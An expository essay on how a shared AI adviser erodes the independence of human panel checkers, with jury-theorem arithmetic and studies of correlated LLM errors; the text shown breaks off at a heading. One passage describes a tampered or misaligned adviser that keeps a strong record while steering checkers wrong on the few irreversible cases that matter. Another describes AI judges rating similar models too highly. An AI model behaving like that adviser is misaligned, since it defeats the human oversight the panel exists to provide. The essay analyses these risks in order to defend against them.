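# Shared AI advisers and the diversity of human checkers

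## Why institutions use many checkers, and what a shared AI adviser changes

Institutions often put one question to several people. Appeal courts assign several judges to a case, journals send a manuscript to more than one referee, and intelligence services ask several analysts to weigh the same report. Each of these people is a checker, someone who judges a proposal, claim or decision and can object to it. A panel is a group of checkers whose judgments an institution combines by vote, average or discussion. Panels exist partly for fairness and legitimacy, and partly for accuracy, since people who err in different ways can catch one another's mistakes. Since the end of 2022, checkers have been able to ask an AI model about the case in front of them, and a handful of companies supply most of the models. A shared adviser is an AI model, or a set of very similar models, that many members of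 a panel consult on the same question.

Suppose nine reviewers vote on whether to approve an irreversible action, such as destroying the last samples of a virus. Each is right 70% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

The majority goes wrong only when at least five of the nine reviewers are wrong about the same case. On average fewer than three are wrong, and if they err independently, five or more are wrong in only about one vote in ten. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of the chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine reviewers are right. The chance of exactly k right answers is C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k), where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of nine. The five terms are roughly 17%, 27%, 27%, 16% and 4%, which add up to about 90%. A majority of three such reviewers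 would be right 78% of the time, compared with 84% for five and 98% for twenty-five.

Independence also makes agreement more informative. All nine reviewers are right together in 4% of votes and wrong together in about one vote in 50,000, so a unanimous verdict is right by odds of about 2,000 to one. If eight of them had merely repeated the ninth's opinion, the odds would be seven to three. A sound panel is usually divided, however. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, derived how often independent judges of equal accuracy split with at least two votes on each side. By their formula, the nine reviewers would split this way about 80% of the time. They suggest the term "dissent deficit" for a panel that splits less often than independence predicts, after allowing for easy questions and unequal skill. An institution could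 look for such a deficit without knowing which verdicts were right.

The general result behind the example is Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that the voters are independent and that each has the same chance of being right, which must be above one half. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth. If each voter's chance of being right is below one half, a larger group is less likely to produce a correct majority. For example, nine independent reviewers who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority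 in only 27% of cases.

Checkers are independent if, given the truth, one checker's mistake makes another's no more likely. Keeping them apart does not guarantee this. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same lying witness, and doctors who have never met may have learned from the same textbook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these common causes, and they usually make errors coincide. A shared adviser is also a common cause. Condorcet's jury theorem can be repaired by treating votes as independent once the common causes are fixed, but it must then allow for misleading cases, in which most voters are more likely to be wrong than right. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version that does so. In their version, majorities in larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the shared circumstances point towards the truth,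 plus half the probability that they point neither way. If the evidence misleads in one case out of ten and favours the truth in the rest, no panel of any size can be more than 90% accurate.

### Error correlation, diversity, monoculture and noise

Error correlation is the degree to which two judges, human or AI, are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measures it for forecasts by correlating two forecasters' errors across many questions. The error on each question is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% for something that never occurred therefore has an error of +0.8. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have a correlation of 1, because they face the same outcomes, so a high value can reflect shared ignorance as well as shared mistakes.

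Predictive diversity is the average squared distance of individual numerical estimates from the group's mean. If three analysts put the chance of an invasion at 20%, 50% and 80%, the mean is 50% and the diversity, in squared percentage points, is 600. If they then talk to the same adviser and revise their estimates to 45%, 50% and 55%, the mean is still 50% but the diversity drops to about 17.

Homogenization means that people's outputs or views become more alike. It has to be measured across people, because an AI assistant may widen each writer's vocabulary while making the writers' work more alike. Monoculture means that many decision makers rely on the same or nearly the same model for advice. It can exist without homogenization if people ignore the model, and people can become more alike for reasons unrelated to AI.

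*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing a tool can do harm even when nothing unusual happens, whereas the farming analogy suggests that the danger comes only from a rare event, such as a pathogen destroying a region planted with one crop. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm uses either its own evaluator's ranking or a common algorithm that ranks more accurately than the evaluators do. Under two conditions on how rankings err, there is always some level of algorithmic accuracy, better than the human level, at which each firm does best by choosing the algorithm, yet the two together hire worse people than if both had kept their evaluators. This happens because the second firm must take the next name on a common list, while its own evaluator would have given it an independent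 ranking of the remaining candidates. The theorem does not apply directly to the nine reviewers, who vote as a panel rather than hire in turn, but it shows that a tool can improve each decision maker individually without improving the group's results.

Noise is unwanted variation between judges who face the same case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, give the example of two judges in one courthouse who impose different sentences for the same crime. Bias is a shared error in one direction. Judges who all sentence a year too long are biased but not noisy. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that the word "unwanted" matters because variation is sometimes harmless or even desirable. Much of the dispute over AI advice is about when variation is unwanted. Differences among nine reviewers who vote together help the panel, but the same differences among nine judges who sit alone make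 a defendant's sentence depend on which judge hears the case.

### Four links from shared advice to missed errors

The worry about shared AI advisers depends on four claims all being true: the models that checkers consult are similar to one another, checkers move towards the models' advice, this changes their verdicts as well as their wording, and the panel catches fewer errors as a result. A different kind of evidence is relevant to each claim.

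When a whole panel uses one AI product, there is little need to prove that its members' advisers are similar. The open question is how similar the advisers are when members each choose their own. Researchers can measure this by testing the models alone on questions with known answers. Spiro gave 568 forecasting questions that had already been resolved to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three different companies. He found a mean error correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that he cites as typical among human forecasters.

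AI models that make similar errors do not harm a panel that ignores them. To show that AI advice changes people's judgments, researchers need to compare judgments made with and without it, ideally in experiments that assign the advice at random. Field records provide weaker evidence. Spiro followed 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The community's forecasts shifted towards the models' answers, but no further than the general drift towards the true outcome would explain. However, his test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. The result shows that similar models don't necessarily make people's judgments more alike, but it is weak evidence that they have no such effect.

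The relevant data for comparing checkers' judgments are their votes, ratings, diagnoses and stated opinions. Much of the evidence for homogenization comes from studies of text, and wording is the easiest thing to measure. But two judges can use the same borrowed phrases and rule for opposite sides, or reach the same mistaken ruling in completely different prose.

We can tell whether a panel catches fewer errors only where there is a known right answer and someone has combined the individual judgments into a verdict. Two measures matter. The dependence penalty is the accuracy a panel would have if its members erred independently, minus its actual accuracy. Accuracy when the adviser is wrong is how often the panel reaches the right answer in cases where its shared adviser gives a wrong one. Overall accuracy can hide a poor result on the second measure, because an adviser that is right more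 often than the checkers may raise the panel's total score even as the checkers stop noticing its mistakes.

### Honest error and a compromised adviser

One danger is that the adviser makes an honest mistake and every checker inherits it. As Sasahara and colleagues point out, individually reliable advisers can fail together without any of them malfunctioning, and a person who sees only the verdicts cannot tell a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which studied AI judges rather than human reviewers, found that a panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

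The other danger is an adviser that someone has tampered with, or one that is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Such an adviser pushes all the checkers the same way, deliberately or at least systematically. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues built writing assistants that favoured one side of a question, a mild version of this problem. Participants who wrote with them adopted the slant in their posts, and their answers to a later survey shifted in the same direction. These participants were giving opinions, though, and had no case to decide.

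When an adviser's errors are honest, its record on past cases is a fair guide to its next one, because honest errors fall where questions are hard or the training data mislead. A compromised adviser may have an excellent record, because it has reason to be right on everything except the few cases that matter to it or to whoever altered it. An action that nobody can undo is likely to be one of those cases. A second model from another company gives some protection against tampering with the first, but much less against an honest error that both models picked up from the same public text. Average accuracy over ordinary cases is almost useless for judging a compromised adviser, so the important test is whether checkers can still reach the right answer against its advice.

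### The main positions

The best-known argument that convergence weakens collective judgment is *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), an opinion paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026. They argue that groups solve problems well because their members differ in language, perspective and ways of reasoning, and that AI models narrow all of these. A language model learns to predict the next word, which favours common continuations over rare ones, and later training on people's preferences reduces variety further. Because millions of people write and think with the same few models, human speech and the text used to train later models also become less varied. In a university article about the paper, *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett quotes Sourati as adding that people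 who never use a chatbot may feel pressure to sound like those who do. The paper reviews other people's studies and reports no new experiment. Its evidence is strongest on style, and Sourati and colleagues list the long-term effects on reasoning as an open question.

Others argue that convergence can be an improvement, because much of the variation among human judges is noise. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend shared algorithms against several standard objections. They accept that a diverse set of algorithms uses information better than one algorithm of the same quality. They reply that one could in principle combine the whole set into a single tool, but doubt that this is always practical. Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 theorem about the two firms.

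A third group thinks the effect depends on how advice is delivered. According to *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a checker who commits to a private judgment before seeing the advice can preserve an extra signal, while one who sees it early may gain knowledge she lacked. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that several advisers can help because their errors cancel, but that pressure to conform to a majority can undo the benefit.

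Finally, some people doubt that human checkers were very independent before they shared an AI adviser. They already had evidence, training and habits of mind in common, and when they deliberate they exchange sources, which makes them more alike but also better informed. On this view, a panel with a shared adviser should be compared with the partly dependent panel that existed before, and the 90% figure for the nine reviewers was always an upper limit.

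## How one adviser affects the accuracy of a panel, in theory

When every member of a panel receives the same advice, each member becomes more or less accurate, and the members become more alike. These changes can push the panel's accuracy in opposite directions. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, both for numerical estimates and for yes-or-no votes.

### Averaging estimates

Suppose several people estimate a quantity whose true value is T. Person i gives the estimate x_i, and the panel reports the mean, M. Each person's error is the distance from her estimate to the mean plus the distance from the mean to the truth:

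x_i − T = (x_i − M) + (M − T)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the people gives

average of (x_i − T)² = average of (x_i − M)² + (M − T)² + 2(M − T) × average of (x_i − M)

The last term is zero, because positive and negative distances from a mean cancel. The left side is the average individual error, the first term on the right is predictive diversity, and the next is the group's error. Rearranging gives the diversity prediction theorem, with all three quantities in squared units:

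group error = average individual error − predictive diversity

In *Metawisdom of the Crowd*, Atwell and Twyman (2023) credit the theorem to Lu Hong and Scott Page. It holds for any list of numbers, whether or not the people who gave them are independent or competent.

Suppose the true value is 100 and three people estimate 80, 110 and 130. Their mean is 106.7, so the group's squared error is about 44. An adviser then tells all three that the answer is 120, and each moves halfway towards it. The table shows the result, along with the result if the adviser had said 90.

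| | No advice | Adviser says 120 | Adviser says 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 80, 110, 130 | 100, 115, 125 | 85, 100, 110 |
| Average individual squared error | 467 | 283 | 108 |
| Predictive diversity | 422 | 106 | 106 |
| Group's squared error | 44 | 178 | 3 |

With advice of 120, the average person improves a good deal but the group gets four times worse. With advice of 90, both improve. Diversity falls to the same level in both cases, because moving halfway to the advice halves everyone's distance from the mean and so quarters the average squared distance. The results differ because the group's mean was already a little too high. Advice of 120 pulled it further from the truth, while advice of 90 pulled it past the truth to a closer point on the other side. We therefore can't tell from a fall in predictive diversity alone whether a group has become less accurate, because that depends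 on the right answer.

The adviser who said 120 was better than a typical member of the group, with a squared error of 400 against 467, but much worse than the group's mean. Because of this gap, people who each take the amount of advice that is best for their own estimates take too much for the group, and the excess grows with the group's size. Suppose errors of this size are typical, and that everyone's errors, including the adviser's, are unbiased and unrelated. A person combining two such estimates does best to weight each in inverse proportion to its typical squared error, so she should give the advice a weight of 54%. But the mean of three such people's estimates has a typical squared error of only 156, so the group does best if its members give the advice a weight of 28%. For a group of nine, the best weight is 11%.

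Atwell and Twyman describe a race between individual accuracy and diversity when many people in an organisation consult the same decision aids in the same way, such as dashboards, test scores and search results. They ran two experiments in which people could choose among several aids. In one, 947 participants predicted a US inflation figure before the government released it, and in the other, 1,198 people estimated the number of sweets in a bowl. Crowds that chose their own aids were more accurate than crowds whose members received the same aids at random. The gain came from the variety of errors that different aids produced rather than from most people finding the best aid, and a panel with a single adviser has no choice of aids.

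Hong and Page are better known for a bolder claim, published in 2004, that a group of randomly chosen problem solvers can outperform a group of the best ones, because the best solvers tend to search in similar ways and get stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized their proof in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014, arguing that the result follows almost entirely from the assumptions. These make the group of top performers, in effect, many copies of one solver who sometimes fails, while the random group is large enough that, for any wrong answer, it includes someone who can improve on it. Her objection doesn't affect the diversity prediction theorem, which is only algebra, but it is a good reason not to read too much into it. Adding a very inaccurate estimator to a panel also raises its diversity, along with its average individual error.

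### Nine reviewers and one adviser

The effect is starker with votes. The nine reviewers are each right 70% of the time, and their majority is right 90.1% of the time if they err independently. In this example, they share an adviser that is right 85% of the time. On each case, every reviewer follows the adviser with probability 0.5 and otherwise judges alone, with the same 70% accuracy as before.

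Each reviewer gets better. Her accuracy is now 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.775.

To find the panel's accuracy, we have to treat the adviser's right and wrong answers separately, because the reviewers' votes are independent only once we know which of the two the adviser gave. When the adviser is right, a reviewer is right if she follows it, or if she judges alone and gets it right: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.85. A majority of nine such reviewers is right 99.4% of the time. When the adviser is wrong, a reviewer is right only if she judges alone and gets it right, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35. A majority of nine such reviewers is right only 17.2% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy is

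0.85 × 0.994 + 0.15 × 0.172 = 0.871

Advice improves each reviewer's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points but lowers the panel's by three. In a thousand cases, the panel would make about 99 wrong decisions without advice and 129 with it. Its errors fall from 84 to 5 on the 850 cases where the adviser is right, but rise from 15 to 124 on the 150 where the adviser is wrong.

If nine reviewers with an accuracy of 77.5% erred independently, their majority would be right 96.8% of the time. The dependence between their errors therefore lowers the panel's accuracy by nearly ten points, enough to cancel the whole benefit of better reviewers. This loss doesn't appear in individual scores, where each reviewer will see that consulting the adviser helped her. Similarly, in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, each of two firms does best by adopting a shared algorithm, although together they hire worse people.

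How much harm the adviser does depends heavily on how often people follow it:

| Chance of following the adviser | One reviewer's accuracy (adviser right 85% of the time) | Panel's accuracy (adviser right 85% of the time) | Panel's accuracy (adviser right 95% of the time) | Panel's accuracy when the adviser is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| 25% | 73.8% | 90.7% | 94.8% | 56.1% |
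| 50% | 77.5% | 87.1% | 95.3% | 17.2% |
| 75% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 95.0% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 95.0% | 0% |

Occasional deference slightly improves the panel's average accuracy, even with the weaker adviser. But the share of the adviser's mistakes that the panel corrects (last column) falls quickly as soon as members begin to defer. When members follow the adviser one time in four, the panel is slightly more accurate overall than one without an adviser, but it corrects barely more than half of the adviser's mistakes.

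These figures are based on the assumption that reviewers judging alone are as accurate on the cases the adviser gets wrong as on the others. But an adviser is more likely to err on hard cases, where people also err more often. Suppose the reviewers' solo accuracy is only 55% on the cases the adviser gets wrong. Their majority would be right in 62% of those cases without advice, but in only 7% if they followed the adviser half the time. The loss is smaller than before because the panel was less accurate on these cases to begin with, but it still corrects very few of the adviser's errors.

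### The point at which a wrong adviser wins

A larger panel might seem to be the remedy. Whether it helps depends on a threshold. Let w be the chance that a checker follows the adviser and p her accuracy when she judges alone. When the adviser is wrong, she votes correctly with probability (1 − w)p. In a very large panel, the share of correct votes will be almost exactly this number, so the majority is right if it exceeds one half and wrong if it falls short. The boundary is

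(1 − w)p = 1/2, or w = 1 − 1/(2p)

If reviewers who are right 70% of the time on their own follow the adviser in fewer than 28.6% of cases, a large enough panel will outvote its mistakes. If they follow it more often than that, adding reviewers makes the panel less likely to correct those mistakes. When they follow it half the time, for example, a panel of three gets 28% of the adviser's wrong cases right, compared with 17% for nine and 6% for twenty-five. The threshold is one case in six for reviewers who are right 60% of the time, and one in two for reviewers who are always right on their own. Philip Boland and colleagues derived this condition in 1989 for voters who defer to an opinion leader.

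Above the boundary, a very large panel is right exactly when its adviser is right, so its accuracy settles at 85%. Adding reviewers can even lower overall accuracy. With the 85% adviser and a following rate of 50%, accuracy is 84.1% for three reviewers, 87.1% for nine and 85.9% for twenty-five. The jury theorem of Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in which larger groups do better, does not apply here. It requires that conditions which put voters' accuracy a given distance below 50% be no more common than conditions which put it equally far above 50%. In this example, each reviewer's accuracy falls to 35% when the adviser is wrong, and no condition puts it at 65%.

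Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, found the same kind of limit on accuracy for panels with no adviser. In Condorcet's model, the last common cause of all the votes is the truth. Dietrich and List argue that in a courtroom, and in many expert panels, it is a body of evidence, which is shaped by the truth and in turn shapes the votes. They proved that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Where the law demands a very high level of certainty, a jury of any size may therefore be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

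An AI adviser that summarises the file for everyone adds another link to this chain. If the file is misleading, the adviser may do little further damage, since the panel would probably have been wrong anyway. The new losses come from cases where the file is sound but the adviser misreads it. A panel that already shared its evidence therefore loses less accuracy than the example of nine independent reviewers suggests, unless the adviser makes many mistakes.

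Institutions can also change the voting rule. Suppose the adviser wrongly recommends approving an irreversible action, and each reviewer follows it half the time. A simple majority approves the action 83% of the time. Requiring eight votes out of nine lowers that to 12%, and requiring unanimity lowers it to 2%. However, when the adviser rightly recommends approval, the action passes only 60% of the time under the eight-vote rule and 23% under unanimity. That trade-off may be acceptable for an action that can't be undone.

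### When following the adviser is right on average

Judged by average accuracy, a panel should follow an adviser that is accurate enough. An independent panel is right 90.1% of the time. If reviewers follow the adviser half the time, their majority is more accurate than that when the adviser is right in more than 88.7% of cases. Following it every time improves on the independent panel only if the adviser is right in more than 90.1% of cases. With an adviser that is right 95% of the time, a panel that follows it half the time is 95.3% accurate and makes fewer than half as many errors as the independent panel.

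Yet the last column of the table is the same for both advisers. When the adviser is wrong, the panel's chance of catching the mistake does not depend on how often the adviser is wrong on other cases. With the better adviser, the panel makes about 47 errors in a thousand cases, and 41 of those repeat the adviser's errors. The adviser alone would be right 95.0% of the time, and the nine reviewers raise that by 0.3 percentage points.

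Reviewers who serve as a safeguard should be judged on the cases in which the adviser is wrong, not on their average accuracy. An institution that wanted only the highest average could use the adviser alone. It keeps reviewers to stop the adviser's errors, and only the cases with such errors show whether they can.

### Whether deference must destroy independence

Some philosophers have argued that voters can defer to a common source and still satisfy Condorcet's assumptions. *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund 1994) is the leading statement of this view. Estlund was answering writers such as John Rawls, who thought it clear that citizens who discuss politics do not vote independently. He replied that independence, as the theorem uses it, concerns whether one voter being right changes the chance that another is right, not whether they tend to vote the same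 way. Two voters who are each right nine times out of ten will usually agree, and may still be independent in this sense.

Estlund then built an example in which an opinion leader, who does not vote, is right 80% of the time. Two voters are each right 60% of the time, and each agrees with the leader in 60% of cases. He chose the probabilities of the eight possible outcomes so that both voters are right in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6), as independence requires. In a comparison case where the voters ignore the leader, each is right only 55% of the time. In this example, deference makes the voters more accurate without making their errors depend on each other.

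In Estlund's example, the two voters are independent overall because two departures from chance cancel out. When the leader is wrong, the voters are always right together or wrong together. When the leader is right, both voters are right in 32.5% of cases, less than the 39% their individual accuracy there would give by chance. Estlund shows that deference does not logically rule out independence. But it is hard to see why people who consult an AI model would fall into this pattern, and in a larger panel the errors of all members would need to be jointly independent, not only independent in pairs. If reviewers follow the adviser on some cases and not on others, without coordinating, their errors are positively correlated whenever the adviser can be wrong. In the example of nine reviewers, the correlation between any two reviewers' being right is only 0.18, but it lowers the panel's accuracy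 by nearly ten percentage points.

*Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) concludes that reliable opinion leaders are the ones who can make Condorcet's theorem fail, because reliable opinions correlate voters' beliefs.

Krishna Ladha had already extended the theorem to correlated votes in 1992, showing that a majority still does better than a single voter as long as the average correlation between votes is low enough. But panels with the same correlation can differ in accuracy. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of three advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right in 50% of cases, exactly two in 30%, and none in 20%. The correlation between any two is about 0.52, yet their majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more often than the 78.4% of an independent panel. If instead all three are right in 60% of cases, exactly one in 30%, and none in 10%, individual accuracy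 and correlation stay the same, but the majority is right only 60% of the time, which is worse than one member alone. When members disagree, the majority outvotes one mistaken member in the first panel and one correct member in the second. To predict what a panel will do, we need to know which of these patterns a shared adviser produces, and a single measure of similarity is not enough to determine that.

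### What a unanimous verdict is worth

A shared adviser also makes a unanimous verdict weaker evidence of the right answer. When the nine reviewers follow the 85% adviser half the time, they are unanimous in 20% of cases, up from 4% when they judge alone. The odds that a unanimous verdict is right are about 63 to one. Someone who knew that each reviewer was right 77.5% of the time, but assumed they judged independently, would put the odds at about 68,000 to one.

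The split rates that Sasahara and colleagues derived stay high even for very accurate panels. Twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority in more than 99.999% of cases, but they split, with at least two on each side, in about 61% of cases. An observer who sees them disagree may lose confidence in a majority that is almost certainly right. The observer may also be reassured by a panel whose members always agree because they make the same mistakes.

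Sasahara and colleagues simulated the effect of shared errors on panels of fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time, using a common random factor that pushes all the verdicts in the same direction. A panel of independent advisers splits in 95% of cases. The rate falls to 82.5% when the common factor accounts for a fifth of the variation behind each verdict, and to 63% when it accounts for half. The rate of unanimous error changes far more. Fourteen independent advisers are all wrong about once in twenty million cases, compared with roughly once in 2,000 when the factor accounts for a fifth of the variation and once in 66 when it accounts for half.

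The rate at which a panel splits is an imperfect test for hidden dependence. Sasahara and colleagues constructed a panel of four whose verdicts are positively correlated but which splits more often than an independent panel, in 40% of cases rather than 26%. Dependence is easier to detect when it comes from an adviser that people follow only some of the time. The nine reviewers split in 47% of cases, whereas independent reviewers of the same accuracy would split in 64%. They split in 40% of the cases where the adviser is right and 88% of those where it is wrong, so a split vote is a sign that the adviser may have erred. An institution that records only the majority's decision loses this information. Sending split votes to a second panel that has not consulted the adviser would recover some of the lost protection.

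### When checkers can see one another's answers

The nine reviewers voted without seeing each other's votes, but on many panels and most public platforms, people see what others have said before they decide. Economists have studied such situations since the early 1990s as information cascades. Once enough people have chosen one option, it becomes rational for the next person to copy them even if her own evidence points the other way, and from then on people's choices give the others no new information.

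*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared AI signal to this model. Users judge one after another whether a news story is true. Each has a private impression, which is right with probability q, and sees the earlier users' verdicts but not their impressions. All users also see the same AI label, which is right with probability α. Each user combines this evidence into a total, in which a signal that is right with probability r counts as plus or minus its log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), depending on whether it points to true or false. She then picks the side the total favours.

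Suppose users' own impressions are right 70% of the time, which is worth 0.85 on this scale, and the label is right 85% of the time, which is worth 1.73. The label calls the story false, and the first user privately thinks it true. Her total is negative (0.85 − 1.73), so she answers "false". She would also have answered "false" if she had privately thought the story false, so the second user learns nothing from her verdict and faces the same calculation, as does every later user. Lu and colleagues call this threshold the Gateway condition. If the AI signal is at least as accurate as one person's impression, private impressions never enter the public record. A thousand matching verdicts then carry only the information of one AI prediction, but an outsider who counts them as separate judgments grows more confident with each one.

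If the label is less accurate than a single impression, early users still act on their own impressions. Suppose the label is right 60% of the time, which is worth 0.41 in log-odds, and each impression is right 70% of the time. If the first user agrees with the label, the public evidence for it reaches 1.25, more than any one impression can overturn, and everyone after her follows the label. If she and the next user both disagree with it, the crowd settles against it. The crowd ends up on the correct side in 89% of cases when the label is right and in 62% when it is wrong. If the label is more accurate than a single impression, everyone follows it, so the figures are 100% and 0%.

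Making the label more accurate changes neither of the crowd's two figures until the label is as accurate as one user, when the crowd's chance of correcting a wrong label drops from 62% to zero. Lu and colleagues also worked out when letting the AI lead is still worthwhile. If impressions are right 70% of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the AI must be right in at least 84.5% of cases. That is lower than the 90.1% the AI needs to replace nine reviewers voting privately, because a crowd whose members copy one another is less accurate than one whose members vote privately. If spreading a falsehood is ten times as bad as missing a truth, the requirement rises to about 98%.

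In practice, the Gateway depends on how accurate users believe the AI to be. In simulations with a label that was right only 55% of the time, crowds reached the correct verdict in about 77% of cases when they gave the label little weight, but in only 55% when users believed it was better than their own judgment. Underrating a good label is a milder mistake, since users only lose the information in it.

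Lu and colleagues then compared the model with human behaviour, using an experiment that Lu and other colleagues had published in 2022. In each of its 480 sequences, eleven participants judged the same news item in turn. Some saw no AI label, some saw it before forming an impression, and some saw it afterwards. The label was right for 75% of the items, while people's own impressions were right only 51.5% of the time. Perfectly rational users who knew these figures would all have copied the label from the first person onwards, giving it as much weight as about 18 other people's judgments.

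About 65% of first users agreed with the label, and all eleven participants matched it in only 4% of the sequences where it came first and 12% of those where it came later. The average user gave the label about half the weight of her own impression, but as much weight as the verdicts of three or four earlier participants if she saw it after forming that impression, and of six if she saw it before. People differed widely. About 46% weighted their own impression well above the label, while about 20% gave the label at least as much weight as their impression and so would follow it at once. The remaining third could not be classified with any confidence.

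The data are inconsistent with the strict version of the model, but a wrong label did pull groups towards the wrong answer. When the label was wrong, the majority reached the truth in 33% to 38% of the sequences, compared with about 54% in the groups that saw no label. When the label was right, the majority did so in 71%. This is a single experiment on news stories, with participants who knew little about the questions, so it is weaker evidence about experienced checkers with evidence of their own. In about a third of the sequences the group settled against the label, whether the label was right or wrong. Participants also leaned the same way on particular stories, so their private impressions were correlated from the start, contrary to the model's assumption.

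Lu and colleagues simulated giving each user a different AI signal instead of one shared signal, in crowds of sixty where 60% of users gave the AI too little weight and 40% gave it too much. With signals that were right 85% of the time, the crowd's accuracy rose from 85% to 99%. In the cases where the shared signal would have been wrong, it rose from 19% to 99%. With signals that were right 60% of the time, overall accuracy rose from 77% to 88%. They also tried calling in an expert whenever the crowd was slow to settle, since slowness suggests that the label may be wrong. This worked much less well, because users who trusted the label too much made the crowd settle at once, so the expert was rarely called.

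The simulation's results depend largely on its assumption that each user's AI signal is drawn independently of the others. If nine reviewers each followed a separate adviser half the time, and the advisers were all 85% accurate with unrelated errors, the panel would reach 96.8% accuracy, the same as a fully independent panel. With a single shared adviser, it reaches 87.1%. If separate advisers often made the same mistakes, the panel's accuracy would fall between these two figures.

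## Whether different AI models make different mistakes

Checkers who use different AI models keep some of their diversity, as long as the models make mistakes on different cases. Suppose the nine reviewers split into three groups of three, and each group consults a different company's model. As before, each model is right 85% of the time and each reviewer follows her group's model half the time. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the panel's majority is right 94.0% of the time, compared with 87.1% when all nine share one model and 90.1% when they use no AI.

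Suppose the three models are always right or wrong together on some fraction of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated on the rest. That fraction equals the correlation between any two models' being right. If the fraction is 0.2, the panel is right 92.6% of the time, and if it is 0.8, only 88.5%. Above about 0.56, the panel would do better with no AI, even though its members use models from three different companies.

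### How researchers measure shared mistakes

The simplest measure, how often two models agree, is a poor one, because good models agree just by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). For two models that are right half the time, the figure is 50%. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020 for comparing image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

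error consistency = (observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches)

Two models match on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If the two models with 90% accuracy match on 91% of questions, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. An error consistency of 0 means that their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means that they always succeed and fail together. When the models are equally accurate, error consistency equals the correlation in the example of the three groups.

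Error consistency counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they chose different wrong answers. To address this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called CAPA. It calculates how often two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options, then corrects for chance as error consistency does. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, which is how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. This works only for questions with three or more options, since two wrong answers to a yes/no question are always identical.

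### Multiple-choice tests

Kim and colleagues used data from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions. Stanford's Helm had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. When two models on Helm both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

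Random picking is a weak baseline, however. Writers of multiple-choice questions try to include tempting wrong answers, and people who don't know the right answer also tend to choose those. We would need people's answers to the same questions to tell whether models share mistakes more than people do.

Pairs of models from the same company shared more of their mistakes, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm, and pairs with the same base architecture shared about 8 points more. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues estimate that on Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. If each is one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. A company's name can also be a poor guide to whether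 models differ. Google's text-unicorn and a model from a firm called Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Two checkers who chose these models for variety would in effect have had the same adviser.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests.

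These shared mistakes matter to a checker who uses one model to examine another model's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, and this held after the researchers adjusted for the models' actual accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that this happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. A review by a second company's model is therefore least likely to catch the errors that both models make.

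### Forecasts, and outcomes that surprise everyone

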